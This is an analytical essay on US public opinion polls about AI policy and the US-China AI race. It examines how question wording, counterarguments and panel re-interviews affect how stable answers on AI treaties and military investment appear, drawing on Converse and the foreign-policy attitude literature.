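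The first article said that the US should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who thought China already had the basic components for winning the race. The second warned that both countries might rush to use military AI that they couldn't fully understand or control, and quoted Elon Musk's prediction that this competition was the most likely cause of a third world war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who thought AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but could do good if people managed it properly.

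People then rated two statements, each of which involved a trade-off. The first was that the US should "invest more in AI military capabilities" to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the US should "work hard to cooperate with China" to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

| Article | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
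|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Danger of war, quoting Musk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Danger of war, quoting Hawking | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The article about staying ahead of China had almost no effect. Its readers were about 3 percentage points less likely to support cooperation than people who read no article, but they were also slightly less likely to support military investment. With about 500 people in each group, differences of up to 6 points could easily be due to chance.

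The Centre reports only one clear effect, which is that the Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. That can't mean 27 percentage points, because the share who agreed fell only from 49 to 46 percent. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree". If people who answered "I don't know" are left out, the average was 0.62 without an article and 0.43 with the Musk article:

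change in score = 0.43 − 0.62 = −0.19

relative change = −0.19 / 0.62 = −31 percent

The 27 percent is probably a relative change of this kind, calculated slightly differently. It looks large because the starting score was low, but a fall of 0.19 is small on a scale that spans four points.

The effect may also be due to chance. In a single comparison, chance would produce a difference this large less than 2 percent of the time. But the experiment made six comparisons, testing three articles against no article on two statements, and the probability that at least one would look this strong by chance is roughly 9 percent. The Hawking article gave the same warning, yet its readers supported military investment only as much as people who had read nothing. Musk's talk of a world war may explain why the results differed, or Hawking's more hopeful ending may have offset the warning, but chance could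 also explain the difference.

The articles may have had so little effect partly because they contained little new information. Everyone had already read about the arms race, and the statements included the main objection to each policy. Many people also thought highly of Chinese AI before reading anything. When Zhang and Dafoe asked half the sample about American AI research and the other half about China's, 46 percent rated America's above average or the best in the world, and 53 percent said the same of China's.

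### Wanting to compete and cooperate

The correlation between people's answers to the two statements was −0.05, so those who wanted more military investment were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. The Centre takes this to mean that many people don't see the two policies as mutually exclusive. But the correlation would also be close to zero if people had no opinion on either policy and answered at random.

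Suppose that of 100 people, 25 agree with both statements, 25 agree only with investment, 25 agree only with cooperation and 25 agree with neither. The correlation between the two answers is zero. This could happen if all 100 answered at random, or if all 100 meant what they said. It could also happen if the 50 who agreed with only one statement have firm and opposite views, while the other 50 tend to agree with everything or avoid commitment. In that case the public would be sharply divided between competition and cooperation, but the correlation wouldn't show it.

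The Centre also says that 29 percent of cooperation's supporters favoured military investment as well. This is hard to reconcile with its other results. About 48 percent of the whole sample favoured investment, so if only 29 percent of cooperation's supporters did, the correlation should have been strongly negative. The figure makes more sense as a share of all respondents. About 49 percent of them favoured cooperation, so roughly six in ten of cooperation's supporters (29 ÷ 49) would then have favoured military investment too.

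American governments have wanted both before. For decades they built nuclear weapons while negotiating limits on them with the Soviet Union. The survey's examples of cooperation were also fairly mild. Common safety standards, or joint projects between American and Chinese laboratories, would not require a smaller military budget.

The weak effect of the articles is some evidence against one kind of non-attitude. If people had based their answers on whatever they had read last, as Zaller and Feldman's theory suggests they might, an article arguing for one side should have moved them. But articles wouldn't move people who answered at random either, so the experiment can't rule out Converse's account. In the group that read no article, 37 percent took no side on military investment, and some of those who took a side may have been guessing.

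According to the Centre, people who read the Musk article were more likely to see the two policies as conflicting. Their correlation was −0.12, compared with −0.06 among people who read no article. With groups of this size, that difference is too small to mean much.

### Safety or the lead

Zhang and Dafoe let people agree with both policies, but some pollsters have since made people choose. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would rather have stricter rules for AI even if this meant "potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". Swartz, the firm's head of product, reports that a majority would, but doesn't give the percentage. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them supported it than opposed it.

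The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when a majority of the 2,299 voters it surveyed preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. A majority also wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI and to slow China's progress. Swartz concludes that voters care about both safety and the lead, and that most choose safety when they can't have both.

This supports the idea that people in 2018 were expressing a real wish for both. Voters choosing at random would have split evenly. They could still have been reacting to the more appealing option, however, and the word "potentially" leaves it uncertain whether choosing safety would mean losing the lead. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing the lead can accept that risk without being willing to accept a certain loss.

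Many voters, especially Democrats, also don't think America has a lead to lose. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 43 percent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic thought China was ahead in AI and 9 percent thought America was, compared with 30 and 17 percent among Republicans. Democrats may therefore have thought America had less to lose from strict rules, which could explain part of the difference between the parties in Change Research's results.

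Fox News also named China, but in the option to move fast rather than the option to be careful. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that about eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage its risks, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly and stay ahead of countries like China. As described, the careful option had a benefit and no stated downside. Voters had to infer that being careful might let China catch up, and those who didn't were answering an easier question than Change Research's.

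### Two sponsors with opposite aims

In 2024, two organisations that wanted different policies asked about AI and China, and both got results that suited them.

TIME published a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious approach to AI. In the poll, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". The careful approach meant stopping the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so someone who cared only about defeating China could have chosen it.

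In another question, 50 percent wanted the US to use its advantage in AI to stop any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing requirements. Twenty-three percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The first option is a kind of restraint, but it assumes that America is ahead and can impose rules on other countries, including China. It would appeal to both people who fear AI and people who want American dominance.

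America's New Majority Project, which is linked to former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, first asked about AI policy without raising the threat from China. Sixty-six percent preferred policies that limited rapid AI development in the US, and 19 percent preferred policies that allowed it. When then asked about the danger of the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI, 43 percent agreed that this was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. The pollsters then repeated the original choice, and support for limits fell to 50 percent while support for allowing rapid development rose to 33 percent.

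The project also found that 74 percent didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI, with 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats saying so. Only 4 percent trusted it a great deal. Much of this may be general distrust of China. It also doesn't necessarily mean that people oppose an agreement, since someone who expects China to cheat might still want a treaty with strict inspections.

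The wordings gave people different reasons to think about:

| Poll | What restraint offered or risked | What speed offered | Restraint | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 2025, in Balara | Managing AI's risks | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024, in TIME | Using America's advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI | Outpacing China | 50% | 23% |
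| America's New Majority Project, 2024, first answer | Limits on rapid development | Rapid development | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, 2024, after questions about China | The same limits, with a Chinese lead in mind | The fastest possible development | 50% | 33% |
| Change Research, 2026, in Swartz | Stricter rules, but perhaps a Chinese lead | Keeping the lead | A majority | Not given |

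Differences between the polls may also come from their samples and dates, but America's New Majority Project asked the same people twice in one survey. Mentioning China cut the lead for restraint from 47 points to 17. Restraint still led, even though the poll's sponsor was looking for arguments against it.

Support also depends on the alternative offered, as it did when Quinnipiac let people choose between stopping AI development and slowing it down. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. Sixty-three percent chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21 percent chose it over mandatory safety and security standards. A politician who says that China makes a ban too dangerous could therefore win over many of the ban's supporters by offering standards instead, without changing their views.

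### How often people give way

America's New Majority Project asked for people's opinion, presented an argument against it, and asked again, a technique American pollsters have used for decades. In 2017, for example, the Kaiser Family Foundation asked whether private health plans should have to cover maternity care. 28 percent of supporters stopped supporting the requirement after hearing that some people would then pay for benefits they didn't use, and 43 percent of opponents stopped opposing it after hearing that plans with maternity care might otherwise become unaffordable for people who needed it.

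A review of 287 such counterarguments in American polls from 1973 to 2018 found that, on average, 38 percent of people gave up their first answer, though the rates for individual counterarguments ranged from 2 to 86 percent. The average was 37 percent both for world affairs and for military conflicts. These figures include people who moved to "don't know" or refused to answer the second time, so fewer than 38 percent switched to the opposite answer.

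Support for limits in the America's New Majority Project poll fell from 66 to 50 percent, so at least 24 percent of the original supporters (16 ÷ 66) changed their answer. The true share could be higher if some other people switched to supporting limits. This minimum is well below the historical average, so there is no sign that the argument about China is unusually powerful.

An average counterargument could still do a lot of damage to a proposal. If 65 percent support a pause, 20 percent oppose it and 15 percent are undecided, and 38 percent of the supporters give way, support falls to 40 percent:

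remaining support = 65 × (1 − 0.38) = 40

If half of those who dropped their support became opponents, opposition would rise to about 32 percent, and supporters of the pause would still narrowly outnumber opponents. If all of them did, opposition would reach 45 percent and exceed support. But an equally effective argument about losing control of AI would cut the original opposition from 20 percent to 12. The result would depend heavily on which arguments reached the public.

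The review also found patterns that the quality of the arguments can't easily explain. People who first said they were in favour switched about 10 points more often than those who first said they were against. People who answered online switched about 14 points more often than those interviewed by telephone. Reading an argument online doesn't make it better, so some of this switching was probably careless. Respondents may also take a question such as "would you still support it?" as a hint that a sensible person would reconsider.

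People switched positions less often on familiar subjects such as retirement and Social Security. AI treaties are much less familiar, which suggests that support for them would be more fragile than average. But how often the public named a subject as the country's most important problem didn't clearly predict switching. Low salience alone is therefore a poor reason to expect support for restraint to collapse.

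### Support after hearing both sides

The Program for Public Consultation gave everyone arguments on both sides before asking for a decision, whereas most counterarguments push people in only one direction. Its 2025 survey included only one international proposal, the treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Under the treaty, a human would have to decide whether a weapon fired, a United Nations agency would inspect member countries' weapons, and other countries would come under pressure to adopt the ban.

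People rated four arguments about the treaty:

| Argument | Very convincing | Very or somewhat convincing |
|---|---|---|
| For: weapons that operate entirely on their own are too risky | 48% | 81% |
| Against: AI weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer, and countries that refuse to sign or that cheat would gain an advantage | 22% | 60% |
| Against: existing treaties already protect civilians | 24% | 64% |
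| For: nobody can know how these weapons will behave until they are used in battle | 34% | 74% |

In the end, 74 percent favoured working towards the treaty and 26 percent opposed it, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats. Sixty percent had found the argument about accuracy and cheating convincing, so at least 34 percent of all respondents were convinced by it and favoured the treaty anyway:

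smallest possible overlap = 60 + 74 − 100 = 34

These people make up more than half of those who found the objection convincing. They may have weighed it against other reasons and decided it wasn't enough to change their minds. That would make them unlike people who drop an opinion as soon as someone challenges it.

But a "convincing" rating may not mean much. Each of the survey's 26 arguments for and against various AI proposals got that rating from more than half of the sample. Some people probably give it to any argument that sounds reasonable. The shares who chose "very convincing" are more informative, and they show a clearer advantage for the treaty's supporters.

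The 74 percent also includes some reluctant supporters. Before the final question, people rated how acceptable the treaty was from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Only 66 percent rated it above 5, so at least 8 percent of the sample favoured a treaty they considered just tolerable or worse. Almost everyone took a side, and the last argument they read was in favour. The pollsters didn't ask for opinions before the briefing, so nobody knows how many people changed their minds.

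Support for the treaty has also declined, from 81 percent in March 2024, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Support for the survey's five domestic proposals changed by 4 points or less over the same period, so Americans hadn't become less keen on regulating AI in general.

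### What if China refuses, or cheats?

The objection in that survey is one of the few in recent polls to mention countries that stay out of an AI treaty or break it. But it doesn't name China, and it combines cheating with claims about accuracy and soldiers' safety, so people who called it convincing may have been thinking only of the soldiers. The treaty would also let countries develop any AI they liked, as long as a human made the decision to fire. Americans might worry much more about cheating if a treaty required the United States to stop developing its best models.

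Other recent questions on international rules do not raise the possibility that China would pull ahead. The AI Policy Institute found 55 percent in favour of international coordination and 26 percent against, but its question was about coordinating standards with allies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, found that people preferred international to national regulation, most clearly for military AI. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. That is mildly encouraging for an agreement, although the opinions of Chinese citizens are weak evidence of what their government would sign or obey.

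A pollster could learn more by randomly assigning people to read one of four descriptions of a treaty. In the first, China would sign and accept inspections. In the second, it would sign but refuse inspections, and in the third, it wouldn't sign. The fourth would repeat the first but add a remark that carried no real information, such as "some people disagree with this treaty".

These versions would help to separate people who reason about the treaty from people who just give way. Suppose a woman supports a treaty because she assumes that China will slow down too. If she learns that China has refused to sign, she may well say "no", because she is now judging a different policy by the same goals. Someone who has never thought about the matter might also change from "yes" to "no", because the question now sounds less pleasant. If most people were like the woman, support would fall as China's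 commitment weakened, and the empty remark would make little difference. If most were like the second person, the empty remark would reduce support about as much as the news of China's refusal.

The existing polls offer only hints. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 43 percent thought a Chinese lead was a greater danger than rapid development at home, but only 33 percent then wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. At least 10 percent of the sample therefore considered China the greater danger and still didn't choose speed. Some of them may have thought America could limit AI and still win the race, and others may not have connected the two questions. The project could check from its existing data whether the people who shifted towards faster development were mostly those who considered China the greater danger. If they were, the argument probably worked by giving them a reason.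 If people who weren't worried about China shifted just as much, many of them were probably taking their cue from the pollster.

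## Do the same people give the same answers later?

To find out whether an answer lasts, pollsters have to ask the same person the same question again months later, and few have done so on AI. Challenging an answer only shows how firm it is at that moment. Most of the apparent evidence of lasting opinion is an overall percentage that hardly changes between polls.

If 60 percent of the public support an AI treaty in both spring and autumn, the answers of 100 people could look like this:

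| | Yes in autumn | No in autumn | Total in spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes in spring** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **No in spring** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total in autumn** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Forty people changed their answer. When the total for a yes/no question stays at *p*, the correlation *r* between the two sets of answers determines how many people switch:

share who switch = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)

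If all 100 people had answered at random with a 60 percent chance of "yes", *r* would be 0 and about 48 would have switched answers. In the table *r* is about 0.17, so these people's answers are only slightly more stable than random ones.

*Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a tracking poll that asked Americans how much they supported or opposed developing AI. Over 82 weeks, the average never fell below the midpoint of the scale. The public as a whole evidently didn't turn against AI in that time, but the average doesn't show whether individual Americans kept the same view.

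An average can stay almost the same while the percentages behind it change. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) lists the average answer to Pew's question on excitement and concern about AI as 2.27 in both 2021 and 2024. TechSpot reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 18 to 9 percent. The 2021 average fits those percentages if "more excited" counts as 1, "more concerned" as 2 and "equally" as 3. On that coding, the 2026 average would be about 2.30, only about 0.03 higher than in 2021 despite the 15-point rise in concern.

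### Two waves are not always a panel

A study with several rounds of interviews, called waves, is a panel only if it interviews the same people again. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and about 1,500 in mid-2023, and compared them as two separate samples. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" for making decisions rose from 23 to 30 percent. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) calls its American data longitudinal, but the researchers excluded anyone who had taken part before.

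Surveys that sample different people each time can still show the minimum share who changed their minds. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, found that support for regulating AI among local elected officials rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023. If the two samples were comparable, at least 18 percent of officials began to support regulation within about a year. Converse had expected politicians' opinions to be much more stable than the public's. But these officials may not have had firm opinions on AI, since more than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. They said "don't know" most often about its effects on international conflict and the chance of a great-power war.

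### The Annenberg panel

The best evidence on AI comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because Annenberg did go back to the same people. Of the 1,330 adults it interviewed in February and March 2026, 1,241 answered again in June and July, a retention rate of 93 percent. The correlations between their answers about four months apart were:

| Question | Correlation |
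|---|---|
| How often they had used AI in the past month | 0.66 |
| AI's expected impact on the United States | 0.64 |
| How much they had heard about AI | 0.56 |
| Support for new data centres in their area | 0.55 |

These figures are higher than the 0.3 to 0.5 in Converse's panel, but his interviews were two years apart. The figure for AI's impact probably also overstates how stable the public's opinions are. It covers only 1,089 people, presumably because it leaves out anyone who was unsure at least once, and those people are the most likely to have no opinion.

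On the other hand, views of AI's impact were about as steady as people's reports of their own behaviour. Some people's use of AI will have changed between February and June, but others must have misremembered or clicked the wrong option. If factual answers are this unsteady, a correlation of 0.64 on a matter of opinion could easily reflect real views.

Opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent, and strong opposition from 31 to 44 percent. Among people who answered both times, opposition rose by an average of 12.5 points. Random switching wouldn't produce this shift, because it should leave the totals about the same. People don't seem to have been following their party either, since opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

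Annenberg doesn't publish a turnover table, but its margins of error allow a rough estimate. Take the view that the government has done too little to regulate AI, which rose by an average of 3.4 points among people interviewed twice, give or take 3.7. Score everyone who adopted this view as 1, everyone who dropped it as −1 and everyone else as 0. The more people moved in either direction, the more these scores vary and the wider the margin becomes. Because of weighting, 1,241 people are about as informative as a simple random sample of 743, so:

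share who moved = (0.037 / 1.96)² × 743 + 0.034² ≈ 0.27

By this estimate, about 15 percent of people adopted the view and 12 percent dropped it, while the overall share holding it rose from 65 to 68 percent. If everyone had answered at random, about 44 percent would have changed their answers. The same calculation for data centres suggests that 19 percent began to oppose them and 7 percent stopped. The estimates assume that weighting reduces precision as much for changes as for single answers. If it reduces precision less for changes, more people changed their answers, although a much higher figure would be hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.55 on data centres.

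None of the repeated questions was about foreign policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked only once about AI's effect on the United States and China, and 30 percent weren't sure. Its August report labels the subject "U.S. competition with China", while its May report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), labels it "Relations between the United States and China". Someone could expect AI to help America compete but ruin relations, so anyone repeating the question would first need to settle the wording.

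### Other repeated measurements

Some of Pew's regular respondents have probably answered its question on excitement and concern about AI more than once, and Pew could match their answers to see how many people changed them. But *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* reports that of nine AI topics Pew repeated between 2021 and 2024, only two appeared in three surveys and the other seven in two. Academic panels have mostly followed attitudes to everyday uses of AI. *A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2025), for example, covered 12 areas, including medicine and teaching.

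No one appears to have published a panel study in which the same people answered the same question about an AI treaty or an AI race twice, so there is no direct evidence of how stable those answers are.

Psychologists who retested people on general attitudes to AI have found their answers fairly consistent. In *Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad*, 378 Chinese postgraduates answered a set of questions about generative AI twice, and their two scores correlated at 0.86. *Development of the nursing artificial intelligence readiness scale for nursing students* reports 0.96 for 45 students after two weeks, although its questions were about readiness to use AI, not policy. In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) retested 150 German students on a 12-question scale after four to five weeks and judged its reliability good.

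These figures can't simply be carried over to a treaty poll. Students are used to answering questionnaires, and after two weeks some may remember what they said. More importantly, each score combines many answers, so that errors partly cancel out. On a scale of 12 equally good questions, a correlation of 0.86 for the whole scale could arise even if each question on its own managed only 0.33:

12 × 0.33 / (1 + 11 × 0.33) ≈ 0.86

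A poll on an AI treaty usually has one question. The retests suggest that many students have a lasting general feeling about AI, but they don't show how consistent the students' answers about a treaty would be.

### Immigration and attitudes toward Jews

Surveys on other subjects better indicate what to expect from single questions. Kustov, Laaker and Reller (2020), in *The Stability of Immigration Attitudes*, analysed nine panels from the United States and Western Europe. Some ran through the financial crisis, the European refugee crisis or the Brexit referendum, when immigration was constantly in the news. In a Dutch panel, 58 percent of people gave the same answer on a five-point scale after one year, and 50 percent still did after nine.

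Kustov and colleagues point out that if 42 percent of people really changed their views every year, almost nobody would give their original answer after nine years. That estimate is too low, because with five options even random answers would match at least a fifth of the time. Converse had also found that answers were hardly less stable over longer intervals, and took this as a sign that most people were answering at random.

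The size of the correlations is better evidence for real opinions. Answers to single questions in the Dutch panel had an average correlation of 0.51 over nine years. Under the simplest version of Converse's model, that implies about half of the public has fixed views on immigration, compared with his estimate of under 20 percent for power and housing. When Kustov and colleagues averaged the six Dutch questions, the correlation rose to 0.72. They conclude that a crisis mostly makes immigration matter more to voters without changing what they think of it.

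*(In)stability in American public attitudes toward Jews* (Cohen 2024) found much less stability on a subject that most people rarely think about. Polls have shown for decades that Americans regard Jews warmly. But in a panel that ran from 2011 to 2020, in which people rated several groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), non-Jews' ratings of Jews correlated over time at only 0.44 to 0.61. Cohen suspects that many of these ratings are non-attitudes. On his account, non-Jews seldom hear much about Jews, but what they hear from political leaders has mostly been positive, so the average stays high while individual ratings change.

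His corrections for measurement error gave mixed results. One suggested that the underlying ratings of Jews were about as steady as those of the political parties, but it still left most of the differences between people's later ratings unexplained. A correlation also depends on how much people differ to begin with. Between November 2019 and September 2020, the typical change in ratings of Jews (a standard deviation of 18.4 points) was only slightly larger than for Republicans (17.4) and smaller than for Muslims (20.1). Ratings of Jews may have low correlations partly because most people like Jews, so small changes can alter who ranks above whom. The same would happen with an AI question on which 80 percent agree.

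| Subject of single questions | Interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of Democrats and Republicans (Cohen) | Varied | 0.79–0.92 |
| Ratings of Muslims (Cohen) | Varied | 0.58–0.78 |
| Immigration (Kustov and colleagues) | Two to twelve years | 0.36–0.71 |
| AI's impact on the United States (Annenberg) | Four months | 0.64 |
| Local data centres (Annenberg) | Four months | 0.55 |
| Ratings of Jews (Cohen) | Up to nine years | 0.44–0.61 |
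| Policy questions in Converse's panel | Two years | 0.3–0.5 |

Only two of Cohen's waves, about ten months apart, covered all four groups, so the correlations for different groups may span different intervals.

An AI treaty is more remote from daily life than a local data centre, and people have had less time to form views on it than on immigration. A correlation much above 0.6 between answers in two interviews would therefore be surprising, even if the interviews were only a few months apart. If Converse's panel marks the low end, the correlation seems likely to be between 0.3 and 0.6. If overall support stayed at 60 percent, between 19 and 34 percent of the public would then change their answer from one interview to the next. This is a guess based on other subjects, and answers about a well-known treaty with a clear party divide could be more stable.

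### How steady are views on China?

Many answers about AI treaties and races probably depend on what people think of China, and those views have changed quickly. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports that 53 percent of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China in July 2025, up from 40 percent a year earlier and the first majority since 2019. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura 2026) reports that support for engagement was 57 percent in July 2026, while 40 percent preferred to limit China's power.

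A swing of 13 points in a year means that at least 13 percent of the public changed sides, and probably more, since some will have switched the other way. But the change varied by party and generation. Support for engagement rose by 19 points among Democrats and 12 among Independents, while most Republicans still wanted to limit China's power. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China*, support rose by 21 points in the youngest adult generation and 10 among Baby Boomers. If people had been answering at random, neither overall support nor the gaps between groups should have moved like this.

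The Chicago Council suggests that Democrats who accepted competition with China under President Biden disliked Trump's version of it, and that higher tariffs made many people value trade. Both would be real reasons to change one's mind, but neither concerns AI. Democratic support for banning sales of sensitive high-tech products to China also fell in the same year, from 78 to 56 percent. If a Democrat's support for an AI treaty rests on views like these, it could weaken under a Democratic president who took a hard line on China. Republicans may be just as responsive to their own leader. After Trump met President Xi in May 2026, Kafura found that 57 percent of Republicans outside the "Make America Great Again" movement favoured engagement, although 63 percent of those within it wanted to limit China's power.

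### Learning or noise?

People who learn about a subject should change some of their answers, so perfectly stable answers would be worrying in a year when AI changed so much. El Baz and Bach (2026), in *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks*, see signs of learning. In 2025, 37 percent of Americans told the Chicago Council they didn't know enough to say whether AI regulation was sufficient. In July 2026, the share was 16 percent.

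If those 21 points represent people who formed an opinion, their opinions were split differently from everyone else's. "Not enough regulation" and "too much" each gained 8 points, and "just enough" gained 5. Among people who took a side, the share wanting more regulation fell from 71 to 63 percent. Excluding the undecided from the 2025 figures would have given a poor forecast of later opinion.

But learning probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The share who didn't know enough to weigh AI's benefits against its risks fell only from 43 to 40 percent, and people who had learned a lot about AI should have found that question easier too. The 2025 questions also covered quantum computing, so a change in wording may account for part of the drop.

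A well-timed panel could separate learning from noise. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) describes a suitable design from another field, in which researchers asked Americans the same five questions about the economy in September, October and November 2026. Little happened between the first two waves, but the midterm elections and a fall in share prices came between the last two.

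On AI, the eventful interval might contain a summit with China or a serious accident. Suppose answers to a treaty question have a correlation of 0.60 across the quiet month and 0.45 across the eventful one. If nobody's real view changed in the quiet month, the 0.60 is simply the question's reliability, and the correlation between people's real views before and after the event is:

0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

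So some people did change their minds. If the correlation had been 0.60 both times, the switching would look like noise, unless the totals had also moved. An event that pushed everyone equally far towards a treaty would change the totals but not the correlation, so researchers need both figures.

Researchers would also need to know who had heard about the event. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* describes a panel begun shortly after ChatGPT's launch, in which researchers linked people's answers to the content of news articles about it. If people learn from the news, those who saw the coverage should change their answers more than those who didn't, in a direction that fits what they saw. They should also keep their new answers in a fourth interview. People who are torn might also switch during the quiet month. Asking them afterwards what they had been thinking about would help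 distinguish them from people who had nothing in mind.

The questions would have to keep the same wording and offer a "not sure" option each time. Including three or four differently worded questions about the treaty in each survey would show whether averaging each person's answers makes them steadier, as it did for immigration.

Such a panel could look steadier than the public because people drop out, and those who remain may care more about the subject. The consumer study began with 1,999 people and kept 1,036. In one of Kustov and colleagues' American panels, the correlation was 0.66 among people who completed every wave and 0.59 when the sample included people who had missed some.

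The interviews may also create opinions. *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) raises the possibility that repeated questions change people's attitudes by making them reflect. That risk seems especially high for AI treaties, since the first interview may be the first time a person has considered one. Researchers could check by asking a fresh sample the same questions in every wave. If the panel members became much more decided than the newcomers, some of their opinions would have come from the survey.

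## Can general values produce steady answers to unfamiliar questions?

Someone who first considers an AI treaty during an interview may still base their answer on values they have held for decades. This is the best argument against dismissing answers about AI foreign policy as non-attitudes. Political scientists developed this argument in response to a much more pessimistic view of the public.

### A moody public

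In the 1920s the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that most people are too busy earning a living to follow foreign affairs. By 1955 he thought the public had been disastrously wrong at critical moments, "too pacifist in peace and too bellicose in war". The political scientist Gabriel Almond warned in 1950 that Americans' unstable moods hindered steady policy. Holsti (1992), in *Public Opinion and Foreign Policy*, calls their view the Almond-Lippmann consensus and describes how Converse's panel seemed to confirm that opinions on foreign affairs had no structure.

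Almond relied heavily on one question, which asked people to name the most important issue of the day. Answers measure salience, which can rise and fall with news coverage while opinions stay the same. In 1970, William Caspary looked at a wider range of questions and found steady support for an active American role in the world.

Later studies found that opinion usually changed for a reason. John Mueller showed that opposition to the wars in Korea and Vietnam grew as American deaths mounted. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro collected more than 6,000 poll questions, and pollsters had asked almost a fifth of them at least twice. They counted only differences of 6 points or more as changes, and found that overall public opinion was about as stable on foreign policy as on domestic issues. Most of the sudden shifts on foreign policy came with wars, confrontations or crises.

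Totals can't show whether individuals kept their views, but Mark Peffley and Jon Hurwitz also ran a panel in the late 1980s, when relations with the Soviet Union were changing fast, and found that people's foreign policy attitudes were very stable. But that result depends on a correction for measurement error, and Converse's defenders would object that such corrections can make random answers look like badly measured opinions.

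None of these researchers found that the public was well informed. Holsti notes that even the Gulf War, which people could watch live on television, raised Americans' knowledge of foreign affairs only modestly. If people knew so little, they must have relied on something else to reach sensible answers.

### From values to policies

Hurwitz and Peffley (1987) proposed in *How are Foreign Policy Attitudes Structured?* that people derive their answers from more general beliefs. In their three-level model, the most general beliefs are core values about the international community, such as whether war is ever moral and whether one's own country is superior to others. These values shape postures, which are broad beliefs about how a government should act abroad. The postures they studied were militarism, anticommunism and isolationism. Postures then shape opinions on specific policies such as defence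 spending, nuclear weapons and trade.

A man asked in 1987 about a missile he had never heard of could therefore answer without learning anything about it. His belief that war is sometimes right would lead him to favour a strong military, and so to support the missile.

The model also suggests why Converse found so little structure when he looked for correlations between people's opinions on different policies. Suppose two policy opinions each have a correlation of 0.6 with the same posture and are otherwise unrelated. The correlation between the two opinions is then only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the opinions depend on unrelated postures, their correlation is zero, even though people derived both from settled beliefs.

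Hurwitz and Peffley estimated their model with a statistical method that allows for errors in people's answers, and according to Holsti they found the structure they expected. But they assumed that people's general values shape their views on policies. Someone might instead dislike a particular war and conclude that wars are wrong, and researchers would have trouble distinguishing the two directions of influence from a survey taken at a single moment.

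Joshua Kertzer and Kathleen Powers suggest thinking of foreign policy attitudes as a network, in which any belief can influence any other. On that view, an opinion about an AI treaty could come from a person's experience with chatbots as easily as from their views on war. The opinion could also change what they think of China.

People's answers also depend on what others think. In *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* (2017), Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff reported five survey experiments in which learning what ordinary people thought influenced respondents at least as much as learning what politicians thought. They argue that people combine such cues with their own general outlook on foreign policy, so neither politicians nor values alone determine their answers. Someone who would support a treaty on principle might oppose it after hearing that most people like them were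 against it.

### Two people and a treaty

Suppose a pollster asks an engineer and a nurse whether the United States should sign a treaty with China limiting the most powerful AI systems. Neither has ever thought about such a treaty.

The engineer has long believed that the Chinese government breaks its promises whenever it can gain by doing so. She concludes that China would keep building AI in secret while America stopped, and says "no". The nurse believes that countries have to solve shared problems together. He thinks of pandemics, decides that dangerous AI could spread across borders in the same way, and says "yes". Each would probably repeat that answer next year. Their answers are non-attitudes under the strict definition, even though neither person answered at random.

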